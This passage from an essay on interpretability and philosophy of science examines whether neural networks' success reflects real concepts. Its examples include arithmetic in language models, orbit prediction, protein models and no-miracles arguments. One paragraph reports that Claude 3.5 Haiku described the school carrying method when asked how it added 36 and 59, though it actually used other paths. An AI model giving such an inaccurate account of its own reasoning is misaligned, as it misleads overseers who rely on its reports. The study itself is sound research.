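The exhaustive check shows that a proof of accuracy doesn't have to describe how the network works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, therefore distinguishes two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is *explanatorily faithful*, over a given range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer closely match the model's activations there.

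For example, we could describe the network trained on addition modulo 113 as "Add the two numbers, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more." This gives the right answer for every pair, so it is behaviourally faithful to any network that does the task perfectly. But it predicts no waves or circles, and no layer of the network contains the plain sum. The clock formula is more faithful because it also predicts the intermediate activations. For a network that averages points, though, it gets an intermediate step wrong, because it places the result for 10 + 4 on the rim of the clock face when the midpoint of 10 and 4 is at the centre.

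To apply the definition of explanatory faithfulness, we have to limit how an explanation's values may map onto activations, as we do with alignment maps. An explanation could also match values that the network hardly uses, such as those of the sixth frequency in the network modulo 113. Interchange interventions can catch this mistake.

An explanatorily faithful account doesn't always explain success either, since we can describe a network that gets every answer wrong just as faithfully. We also have to show that the network's steps suit the task, in the spirit of Shea's condition. For modular addition, we can show this mathematically, because cos(w(a+b−c)) reaches its maximum when c equals a + b modulo P. For a weather model, we would have to rely on evidence rather than a proof.

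### How do language models add?

Large language models learn to add from text, and researchers have proposed several accounts of how they do it. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, another uses the 6 and the 9 to work out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. That method also gives 95, but the model did not use it. Tracing a single sum shows how the model reached that answer, but not what share of its correct answers it reaches this way.

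*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) argues that three language models use a version of the clock. They represent numbers along a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, so that a number's position also reflects its size. In one model, layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, a helix with only nine parameters fitted the activations better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. This fit is strong evidence about what the activations encode, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's accuracy the helix explains, for the same reason that a probe score doesn't.

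*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) proposes instead that language models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each apply a simple rule, such as raising the scores of answers in a certain range. It attributes most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic to the combination of these rules, and is the only one of these three accounts to attribute a share of correct answers to its proposed mechanism. But the individual rules are less tidy than this description suggests. For example, the paper classifies one neuron as favouring answers between 4 and 6 and answers of the form 005, but the ten numbers that this neuron promotes most include 948, 891 and 324 as well as 5, 05 and 005.

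The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 responds to one point on a circle that repeats every ten numbers, and a neuron that favours answers between 40 and 60 responds to an arc of a circle that repeats every hundred. McCracken and colleagues similarly described the neurons of small networks as responding to sets of numbers that are close together on a circle. Someone who looked at such neurons one at a time might see only unrelated rules, as with Othello-GPT.

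A result reported in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) supports this reading. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B uses one mechanism for several kinds of addition, including sums with months, weekdays and hours. It adds in base ten, using circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, rather than a separate circle of twelve for months. To find the month five months after September, for example, a model could add 9 and 5 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. Each circle alone leaves several answers open, so the model has to combine them to get a definite answer. The circle with period 10 shows that a number ends in 4 but can't distinguish 14 from 24, while the circle with period 20 can.

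If this is right, it explains more than the model's accuracy on the sums the researchers tested. Memorising which month follows which would not help a model get hours right, but a shared mechanism should work for both, as long as the model uses it for the new problem. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* attaches the same condition to its prediction about unseen sums. A further test is whether the mechanism also works when the same sum appears in words or in computer code, which *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) investigates for the heuristic neurons. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

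## Can a model succeed without the concepts we expect it to have?

Networks that learn modular addition use methods unlike those we teach children, and networks trained on scientific problems could also use unexpected methods. Physicists explain the paths of the planets by gravity, but a network could predict those paths accurately without the feature for gravitational force that we might expect it to have. Johannes Kepler predicted the paths well in the early seventeenth century by treating them as ellipses, decades before Isaac Newton explained them by a force. An accurate network could use the concept of an ellipse, the concept of gravitational force, or neither.

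### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences. Each sequence listed the positions of a star and up to ten planets at intervals of a week or six months, and the transformer learned to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

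They then tested whether the network had acquired Newton's law of gravitation:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues *fine-tuned* the network (trained it further on a new task) to output the size of the force. They then used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of 1,000 answers each from the network.

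| Sample | Formula that best fitted the network's answers (F is proportional to this) |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three leave out distance. The search method did not cause this failure. When Vafa and colleagues gave the same task to a simple predictor with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from the predictor's answers all five times.

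The table's five formulas show that the fine-tuned network doesn't follow Newton's law. They are weaker evidence for Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from one test set and one fine-tuned network, which computes a single function. If no short formula fits that function, symbolic regression will return whichever poor formula happens to suit each sample, so five different formulas don't show that the network follows five different laws.

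Vafa and colleagues also ran a broader test, without a formula for force, of whether the network had learned to organise orbits by their *state*. The state is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies, which determine what happens next in Newtonian mechanics. They made 100 small datasets, each with 100 points from different orbits, labelled with a simple function of the state, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each. With so few labels, each copy had to extrapolate to other orbits. If the network had learned to organise orbits by state, each copy should have given similar answers for similar states, whatever the function was. Instead, the copies often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

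This test is called an *inductive bias probe* because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some answers over others when the data allow several. A network trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also did badly on the probe. Networks trained on Othello tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Grouping boards this way loses information about the position but still lets a network play legal moves.

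### What the failure leaves open

Fine-tuning changes a network, so a failure afterwards may be caused by the fine-tuning. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbital experiment and compared several ways of looking for force. They tested each on 50 sets of solar systems unlike those in training. A linear probe on the frozen original network gave estimates that correlated with the true force at 0.91. A linear probe on the raw coordinates reached only 0.45, so the network had already partly computed force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05.

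The star had the same mass throughout the fine-tuning data. The neurons that fine-tuning changed most became less correlated with the planet's speed and its distance from the star, but not with mass. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have damaged the information it was supposed to reveal. Fine-tuning can also mislead in the opposite direction. None of the networks that Internò and colleagues trained on simulated supernovae predicted them well, and frozen probes for energy reached a correlation of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised this to 0.71, presumably by adding information that the network had lacked.

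The negative result of Vafa and colleagues therefore concerns how the network adapts to new tasks, and the network could still have a feature that tracks force. But the successful probe doesn't show that the network uses such a feature to predict orbits, and a related experiment gives a reason to doubt that it does. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, studied networks that predict the next state of a physical system. In a network trained on a swinging pendulum, a linear probe recovered energy almost perfectly, but swapping in the energy value from another state changed the prediction no more than a swap along a random direction did. In a network trained on orbits, the probe accounted for 80% of the variation in energy, and the swaps again had no systematic effect.

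This makes sense, because a pendulum's present position and speed already determine its next ones, so the network doesn't need energy, even though it can be calculated from them. Liao and Cao also compared twelve networks on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve, but six failed on data where the shortcut no longer worked. A score based on swaps separated the two groups and had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on the new data. That figure mostly reflects the gap between the cluster of failures and the cluster of successes, so it doesn't show that the score could rank networks in between.

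In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) propose that networks like the orbital one fit ellipses instead of using force. They first found a flaw in the original design by Vafa and colleagues, who had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so nothing in the input showed that neighbouring bins were close together in space. The trained network had only partly learned this. A linear probe on its token embeddings accounted for 86% of the variation in the coordinates, which made the embeddings a poor basis for calculating distances.

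Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use and probed it for force and the shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | Variation in force recovered | Variation in ellipse shape recovered |
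|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Two positions are enough for Newton's method. If the time step is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration is the force divided by the planet's mass. With a hundred positions, a network can fit an ellipse to all of them and continue along the curve. This is less sensitive to noise, and the networks with more positions did predict better. So the network that tracked force most accurately was not the one that predicted most accurately.

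These are still probe results, and each quantity can be worked out from the other with a little extra information, which may be why neither falls below about 90%. Only interventions could show which one each network uses. Which one it uses would matter if a second star passed by, because the planet would leave its ellipse but the law of gravitation would still hold. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network based on force would do better in such unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this.

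### Protein structure from stored fragments

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. A *protein language model* learns from amino acid sequences alone, by predicting hidden amino acids. One such model, ESM-2, contains a lot of information about shape. Researchers can use it to predict *contacts*, pairs of amino acids that end up close together when the chain folds.

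*Protein contacts are already in the attention* (2026) reports that researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find features in ESM-2 for binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains, all of which biologists already recognise. We might conclude that ESM-2 predicts structure well because it has learned the concepts of biology.

In *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) considered three hypotheses: that ESM-2 has learned the physics of folding, that it stores a separate model of each protein family, or that it stores statistics about pairs of short segments that can occur in many families. They concluded in favor of the third.

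They tested the first hypothesis on 18 isoforms, here protein variants that lack part of the complete protein's folded structure. One variant of myoglobin lacks two of the usual helices. The structure predictor built on ESM-2 gave the remaining chain almost exactly the shape it has in the complete protein. That shape would expose a cleft of water-repelling amino acids where the helices should be, so a real chain would be unlikely to fold that way. AlphaFold2 made the same mistake. ESM-2 also does better on proteins with many similar sequences in its training data, which should not matter to a model that had learned the physics.

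To decide between the other two hypotheses, Zhang and colleagues hid all of a sequence except two segments of 11 amino acids that touch in the folded protein. They then revealed more of the sequence and checked when the predicted contact returned. For segments more than 100 positions apart, ESM-2 recovered half the contacts once it had 30 neighbouring amino acids on the outer side of each segment. Revealing neighbours was about 2.5 times as effective as revealing the same number of amino acids at random. If ESM-2 had to recognise the whole family first, amino acids from anywhere in the protein should have helped about as much.

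The contacts also tended to return suddenly. In SusD, a starch-binding protein, ESM-2 predicted no contact between two helices when given 13 neighbours on each side, but predicted the complete contact when given 14. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that ESM-2 looks up stored pairs of segments, though a calculation with a sharp threshold could produce the same jump.

### Are the statistics enough?

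These statistics come from evolution. If one of two touching amino acids mutates, a matching mutation in the other may preserve the contact, so the two positions tend to vary together across related proteins. Older methods line up many related sequences and estimate these pairings directly. Zhang and colleagues extracted comparable pairings from ESM-2 by changing each amino acid to every other one and recording how the model's predictions changed at all positions. For a protein of length L, they took the L/2 strongest pairings between positions far apart in the sequence. On average, 80% of these were real contacts, compared with 67% for a standard linear model fitted to aligned sequences.

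Batra and Keluskar (2026), in *Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling*, asked whether protein models compute contacts solely from pairs of positions that vary together. They renamed the amino acids the same way in every sequence, as in a simple letter code. Positions that varied together before the renaming still do afterward, and Batra and Keluskar proved that two standard statistical methods must therefore predict the same contacts.

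Averaged over nine proteins, ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its original predicted contacts when all twenty amino acid names changed at random, but 65.5% when amino acids exchanged names only with chemically similar ones. The number of changed letters can't explain this difference. In one protein, swaps between similar amino acids altered 76 of the 104 positions and preserved 70% of the contacts, while random substitutions at the same 76 positions preserved 1%. A version of ESM-2 with 3 billion weights did no better under random renaming than one with 8 million.

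This rules out that ESM-2 works like the older methods, but it doesn't count against Zhang and colleagues' explanation, because a model couldn't find segments stored under their original letters once the letters had changed. It doesn't count against physics either. A renamed sequence describes a different molecule, which probably wouldn't fold into the same shape, so a model that had learned the physics of folding should also change its prediction. The isoforms are much better evidence on that question. Batra and Keluskar's more telling result concerns MSA Transformer, a model that takes a whole set of aligned sequences as input. Its input still contained all the pairings after the renaming, yet it kept only 15% of its contacts.

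The stored segments and the biological features may both help explain ESM-2's accuracy. To look up a pair of segments, a model has to recognise each one, and a feature for a structural motif could do that. The feature would then be part of the explanation, but only together with the stored information about which motifs touch, which a list of features leaves out. *Protein contacts are already in the attention* argues that one can read the contacts from ESM-2's attention heads, after choosing the best heads on as few as ten proteins. That would fit this explanation, because attention heads relate one position to another.

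Autoencoder research has begun to connect the two findings. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses Zhang and colleagues' method to test whether an autoencoder's features, taken together, preserve ESM-2's information about contacts. A more specific experiment would switch off the features for two motifs that touch. If ESM-2 finds contacts by recognising motifs, the predicted contacts between those two should disappear and most others should remain.

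### Clever Hans and Actually Smart Hans

Scientists had the concepts of force, energy and binding sites before they looked for them in a network. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, considers networks that succeed by using something for which nobody has a concept.

Boge takes a modest view of concepts as fairly stable representations that can be revised and recombined, and that we attribute to people and animals to explain what they can do. For example, a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat, seems to be combining ideas of particular dogs with ideas of what a dog can be. Boge hesitates to attribute even such modest concepts to neural networks, partly because of the kinds of mistakes they make. He suggests that they have *functional concept proxies*, internal structures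 that give a network the abilities a concept would give a person, or better ones, but that sometimes fail in ways that reveal them as stand-ins. ESM-2's stored segments may be an example, since they do much of what an understanding of folding would do for a biochemist but fail when two helices are removed.

A proxy may also track the wrong thing. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to answer arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof, but he was reacting to small, unintended movements of the people asking. Machine learning researchers call it a *Clever Hans problem* when a network relies on subtle features of its data that don't hold elsewhere. A tissue classifier would have this problem if it relied on one hospital's way of staining slides.

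Boge's *Actually Smart Hans problem* is the reverse. A network trained on a large, poorly understood dataset relies on something in it that does hold elsewhere, but that no human can recognise or has a concept for. The network predicts well for a good reason, but scientists are no closer to understanding the subject. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit who made much the same complaint about AlphaFold.

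The two problems look alike on the original test data, because in both cases the network is accurate and researchers can't find the concept they expected. Data from another source can expose a Clever Hans, but it is harder to find out what an Actually Smart Hans is tracking. Researchers can't train a probe for a concept that no one has, and whoever labels an autoencoder's feature will probably choose the nearest familiar concept.

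Boge's account also needs evidence about particular networks. He defines a proxy partly by the abilities it provides, so saying that a network succeeds because it has proxies explains little until someone identifies the structure that serves as a proxy and shows that the success depends on it.

### An unexpected sign of Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes an attempt to learn something new from a network in this way. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights that the company Prima Mente had trained on DNA. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments of DNA in blood. The data came from 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

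Goodfire expected the classifier to depend mainly on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that affects which genes are active, because earlier research had linked the disease to changes in it. Probes showed that Pleiades encoded both the methylation and the length of each fragment, but they didn't show which one mattered to the classifier. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated each feature's influence from how much a small change in the feature would change the classifier's output. Nine features were responsible for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

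Goodfire then tested fragment length without the network. It computed seven statistics of length for each of 354 regions of the genome, selected 11 of the resulting 2,478 numbers, and combined them in a simple formula. It did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cell types the fragments came from. The table shows how well each formula distinguished patients from healthy people among 25 people from a different study.

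| Information used | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The final classifier did no better than guessing on Parkinson's disease (0.51), so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

With only 25 people, the intervals overlap so much that fragment length may not be the better predictor. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease or may correlate with something else, such as how the samples were collected. Testing on a second study helps exclude artefacts peculiar to the first, but it wouldn't expose an artefact that both studies share, for example if both had stored patients' blood for longer than other people's.

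The test suggests that fragment length carries enough information to predict the disease, and the influence estimates suggest that the classifier uses it. To show that the classifier is accurate because it uses fragment length, Goodfire would still have to scramble the nine features and measure how much accuracy falls on new patients. But the case is more hopeful than the one Boge describes, because fragment length is an ordinary concept. The surprise was only that it might matter for Alzheimer's.

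### Fractured understanding

Freeborn's *Fractured Understanding Hypothesis* is a general description of networks that succeed in these unexpected ways. He proposes that deep learning systems often meet his conditions for understanding, because they capture real regularities more compactly than a list of cases would. But he thinks they fall short of scientific understanding, because their internal variables don't correspond to the natural variables of the subject and they rely on many pieces that each work locally, where a scientist would look for a few general principles.

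The way networks calculate makes this plausible. A network built from ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero, divides its possible inputs into regions and applies a different linear formula in each. A very small one computes

y = ReLU(x) + 2 × ReLU(x − 1)

A small network can approximate y = x² fairly well for inputs from 0 to 2 using two straight lines, y = x for inputs between 0 and 1 and y = 3x − 2 for inputs above 1. It is exactly right at 0, 1 and 2, and at 1.5 it gives 2.5 instead of 2.25. But no part of it squares a number, and at 4 it gives 10 instead of 16. A larger network can use many more lines and be accurate over a wider range, still without any part that represents squaring.

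Fracture in this sense is a matter of degree, so the hypothesis is hard to refute with a single example. It is more useful for predicting where a network will fail. If ESM-2's knowledge consists of pairs of segments, the model should make errors when both segments are present but the protein around them has changed, as in the isoforms. Some networks may also be less fractured than others. Liu and colleagues got an almost perfect encoding of force, a single principle that covers every orbit, by letting their networks use only two past positions, but those networks predicted the orbits less accurately.

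## Is predictive success evidence that a model's features refer?

If a model's accuracy were good evidence that its features refer, researchers could learn something about its inner workings without looking inside. The inference from accuracy to reference is the AI counterpart of Laudan's S3, the claim that a theory's success is a sign that its terms refer. In 2024, Darrell Rowbottom, William Peden and André Curtis-Trudel adapted the no miracles argument to AI systems. They argued that it is as good for AI systems as for scientific theories, so people should accept both versions or neither. They didn't claim that the argument is sound.

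### How often do models succeed?

The simplest no miracles argument is about a single theory. An approximately true theory would probably succeed and a badly false one probably wouldn't, so a theory that succeeds is probably approximately true. This inference commits the base-rate fallacy, because it ignores how many theories are approximately true to begin with. Suppose 10 theories in 1,000 are approximately true, and that 90% of those succeed, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 9 approximately true theories succeed along with 99 others, so a successful theory has about an 8% chance of being approximately true. Realists can't simply assume that a larger share of theories is approximately true, because their opponents deny that.

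Rowbottom and colleagues use a newer version, which Richard Dawid and Stephan Hartmann formalised. It estimates the missing number from how often theories in a field succeed, which we can observe. Let h be the share of approximately true theories that succeed, l the share of other theories that succeed, r the share of all theories that succeed, and p the unknown share that are approximately true. Then

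r = h × p + l × (1 − p)

so

p = (r − l) / (h − l)

and the chance that a successful theory is approximately true is h × p / r. In the example that Rowbottom and colleagues use, h is 0.9, l is 0.1 and r is 0.3. This makes p equal to 0.25, and a successful theory has a 75% chance of being approximately true. The table shows what happens at other success rates.

| Share of theories that succeed (r) | Share that are approximately true (p) | Chance that a successful theory is approximately true |
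|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.0625 | 37.5% |
| 0.18 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 90% |

If only 15% of theories succeed, most of the successful ones are false, even though a false theory has only a 10% chance of succeeding. The result is also sensitive to l, the share of false theories that succeed. If r, the share of all theories that succeed, stays at 30% but l rises from 10% to 20%, the chance that a successful theory is true falls from 75% to 43%.

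### Which models belong in the count?

The AI version has the same form, with "accurately represents its target" in place of "is approximately true". Rowbottom and colleagues find it natural to think that h is high and l is low for many successful AI systems, but they don't estimate either number. They also need a success rate, and that rate depends heavily on which systems we count.

Suppose researchers build 1,600 models, of which 100 are accurate and 1,500 are inaccurate. If 90 of the accurate models and 150 of the inaccurate ones succeed, the success rate is 15%, and 90 of the 240 successful models, or 37.5%, are accurate. Now suppose the researchers discard nine in ten of the failures without telling anyone. The remaining 376 models have a success rate of 64%. If we put 64% into the formula and leave h and l unchanged, we get a 95% chance that a successful model is accurate, even though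 the successful models are the same 240 and only 37.5% of them are accurate.

Leaving l at 10% is a mistake, because 150 of the 285 inaccurate models that remain succeed, which is more than half. Real counts are likely to have the same problem, since the argument is about predictive systems that scientists use, and scientists seldom keep using systems that fail. To avoid it, a count would need to include abandoned training runs and unpublished models.

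### Accuracy instead of truth

Rowbottom and colleagues consider three reasons why an argument about theories might not carry over to AI systems. One is that a neural network contains no sentences, so nothing in it seems capable of being true. They reply that truth is only one kind of accurate representation. A map, for example, can show the course of a river more or less accurately without being true or false. Many philosophers already think of scientific theories as collections of models rather than of sentences, so they would also have to restate the original argument in terms of accurate representation instead of truth.

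Another objection is that a scientific model may represent something only if a person intends it to. Ronald Giere argued for this view partly because any two things are similar in some respects, so someone has to decide which similarities matter. He also pointed out that similarity runs in both directions, while a portrait represents its sitter without the sitter representing the portrait. Rowbottom and colleagues answer that both problems disappear if the model is *about* its target, and that naturalistic theories of content, such as Shea's, explain how an internal state can be about something without anyone intending it to be. Their argument therefore depends on one of those theories being correct, which exposes it to Bishop and Stich's objection to flights to reference.

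The remaining difficulty is that nobody can point to a theory inside a network, but scientists don't make predictions from a theory alone either. When Urbain Le Verrier predicted Neptune's existence in 1846 from irregularities in Uranus's orbit, he used Newton's law of gravitation together with estimates of masses, an idealised solar system and many mathematical approximations. He also used the Titius–Bode law, a rule for the planets' spacing that works for some of them but is far from true in general. Rowbottom and colleagues conclude that success supports the overall accuracy of everything used to make a prediction, and that this applies equally to a network.

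This reply makes the argument much less useful for interpreting features. If Le Verrier could find Neptune using a false law, an accurate network may contain features that are just as wrong, and we can't identify them from its overall success.

### What is AlphaFold accurate about?

Rowbottom and colleagues apply their argument to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acids. The first part of the system compares the protein with related ones and predicts which amino acids end up close together. The second part turns this prediction into positions in space and refines them. In CASP14, a contest for such systems, AlphaFold 2's median error along the backbone of a protein was 0.96 ångströms (less than the width of an atom), while the runner-up's was 2.8. Rowbottom and colleagues think this success would be much less likely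 if AlphaFold 2 systematically misrepresented proteins, for example by breaking basic rules of geometry.

It is hard to say what AlphaFold 2 has to represent accurately to succeed. If it is only the finished structure, the conclusion is trivial, because an accurate prediction of a structure is an accurate representation of it. A conclusion about features requires showing that something earlier in the computation is accurate, such as an estimate of which amino acids touch or a principle that determines how proteins fold.

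*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* points out that biologists know of no general principle that explains how proteins fold, so they can't check whether AlphaFold has found one. The paper argues that untested predictions count as scientific knowledge only if they follow from principles that are themselves scientific knowledge. It compares AlphaFold with a guru who reliably predicts which discoveries will deserve a Nobel Prize. We might trust the guru's next prediction, but we wouldn't give the guru the prize for it. The paper still concludes that AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge, and that science can know a principle that no human can access. This conclusion seems to assume that AlphaFold contains such a principle, which is what the no miracles argument was supposed to show.

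### Do inaccurate models rarely succeed?

Researchers can test the premise that inaccurate models rarely succeed by giving a successful model inputs on which an accurate representation and a convenient substitute would lead to different predictions. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) did this with AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, four successors of AlphaFold 2. These models predict the structure of a protein together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. They are very successful. On one standard test, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true positions without being given the binding sites, compared with 38% for the previous best method.

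A ligand stays in its binding site because of forces between its atoms and those of the protein. Masters and colleagues therefore altered the site so that the ligand should no longer fit or stick. They made three versions of each protein:

- In the first, they replaced every amino acid in the site with glycine, which has almost no side chain and so offers the ligand little to hold on to.
- In the second, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky and should fill the pocket.
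- In the third, they replaced each amino acid with one that has very different properties.

They first tried this on CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, a negatively charged molecule that cells use to carry energy. When they replaced the positively charged amino acids that anchor ATP with glycine, all four models still put ATP in the same place. With phenylalanine, two models kept ATP entirely inside the site and the other two kept it nearby. In several of the altered proteins, atoms overlapped in physically impossible ways.

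CDK2 with ATP was in the models' training data, so they might have memorised it. But three of the four also left a ligand almost unmoved in all three versions of MEK1, a complex not in their training data. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Among the complexes it predicted with high confidence, it placed 78% of ligands correctly in the original proteins. After the alterations, it still put 42% to 52% in the original position.

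The glycine results are the easiest to question. Nobody measured where ligands bind in these altered proteins, and an empty pocket might still hold one loosely. The models also have to put the ligand somewhere, even if it wouldn't bind at all. The phenylalanine results are stronger evidence, because two atoms can't occupy the same place however strongly the ligand binds. The models did respond somewhat to chemistry in another test, where Masters and colleagues weakened a sugar's binding by adding methyl groups. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first addition, and AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually.

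So if the target is the physics of binding, these models succeed while misrepresenting it. This doesn't establish how often inaccurate models succeed, especially since the four models are similar in design and so aren't independent cases. But the example that gave 75% would give only 43% if that rate were 20% instead of 10%, so the argument needs better evidence that the rate is low than the assumption that misrepresentation would probably show up in the predictions.

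A defender could reply that the models instead accurately represent which kinds of site on natural proteins bind which kinds of ligand. This would explain their accuracy on natural proteins and their errors on altered ones. The reply is plausible, but we learned what the models might represent from the experiment, not from their success.

AlphaFold 2's structures are accurate enough to be useful. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that researchers searching for new ligands did about as well with AlphaFold 2's structures as with structures from experiments. However, the programs they used to fit ligands into these structures score the results with physics-based formulas. Their success is therefore good evidence that AlphaFold 2 gets the shapes right, but not that it represents physical forces.

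### Looking inside AlphaFold 3

Jeffrey Skolnick and colleagues wrote in 2021 that AlphaFold 2 works out the complex relationships among amino acids that determine a protein's structure. Rowbottom and colleagues agreed and added that, if their argument is sound, AlphaFold 2 also represents those relationships. In *AlphaInterp*, Feldman and Skolnick (2026) examined the activations of AlphaFold 3 on 400 proteins whose structures became public after the model's training cutoff.

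AlphaFold 3 keeps one set of activations for each amino acid and another for each pair. Feldman and Skolnick trained linear probes on both at several stages. Near the start, a probe on the pair activations accounted for 31% of the variation in the distances between amino acids, and this rose to 47% at the last stage before the model generates coordinates. The balanced accuracy of a probe for whether two amino acids touch rose from 64% to 70%, where guessing would score 50%. Information about shape therefore becomes easier to read at later stages of the model.

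They also removed the alignments, the lists of related sequences that AlphaFold 3 normally receives with each protein. Without them, its average score for matching the real structure, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.94 to 0.54. They conclude that AlphaFold 3 works much like an advanced fold-recognition system, which uses a protein's evolutionary relatives to identify its likely shape. This conclusion fits the binding-site results and *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, which reports that predicted structures stay the same under mutations that should physically change them.

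The fall in accuracy shows that AlphaFold 3 needs evolutionary information, but the model might use this information to build an accurate representation of distances. The probes partly support that idea, though less than the model's success might suggest. Its predictions were almost perfect, yet the best linear probe of the pair activations explained less than half of the variation in distance. Later layers must recover the rest in a more complicated way. Inferring from the model's success that it has a direction for each distance would have been wrong, or at least premature.

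Patching gave a similarly limited result. When Feldman and Skolnick transplanted the pair activations of a well-predicted protein into runs on poorly predicted ones, the model became much more certain about distances but no more accurate, because the activations came from an unrelated protein. The experiment shows that these activations control confidence, but not how much any particular feature among them contributes to correct structures.

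### Quasi-representations

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel have since replaced the argument with a weaker one. The abstract of a talk, *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?*, mentions two doubts about whether the earlier version was as plausible as the traditional argument. They present the new version in *Explaining AI's successes*, where they infer only that a successful model contains quasi-representations, which would be representations if they were about something.

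The weaker conclusion, that a successful model contains quasi-representations, is safer because any real representation is also a quasi-representation. The weaker conclusion is therefore at least as probable as the claim that the model contains representations. It also avoids the dispute over theories of content, since antirealists can accept it without adding, as realists can, that the quasi-representations are about the world.

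But an argument for quasi-representations doesn't show that features refer, since a bag of crisps glued to the right lever of the rain box would also count as a quasi-representation.

The main example in *Explaining AI's successes* is GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) reports that GraphCast, which learned from records of past weather, beat the best conventional system on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day global forecast in under a minute. Conventional systems solve equations for the movement of air and heat. GraphCast might therefore have internal states that play the role of some of the quantities in those equations, whether or not the states are about anything.

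Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against the charge that it is trivial. If we may imagine that an internal state is about anything we like, almost any state would be a representation of something. We could take one of GraphCast's activations, imagine that it is about the price of wheat, and call it an inaccurate quasi-representation. To say something informative, we have to specify what the state would be about and require it to be accurate under that interpretation. We should also require the model's later steps to use it accordingly. For example, we might find a pattern that follows a low-pressure system across the map, move the pattern 100 kilometres east, and check whether the forecast storm moves with it. A positive result would be informative whether or not we called the pattern a quasi-representation.

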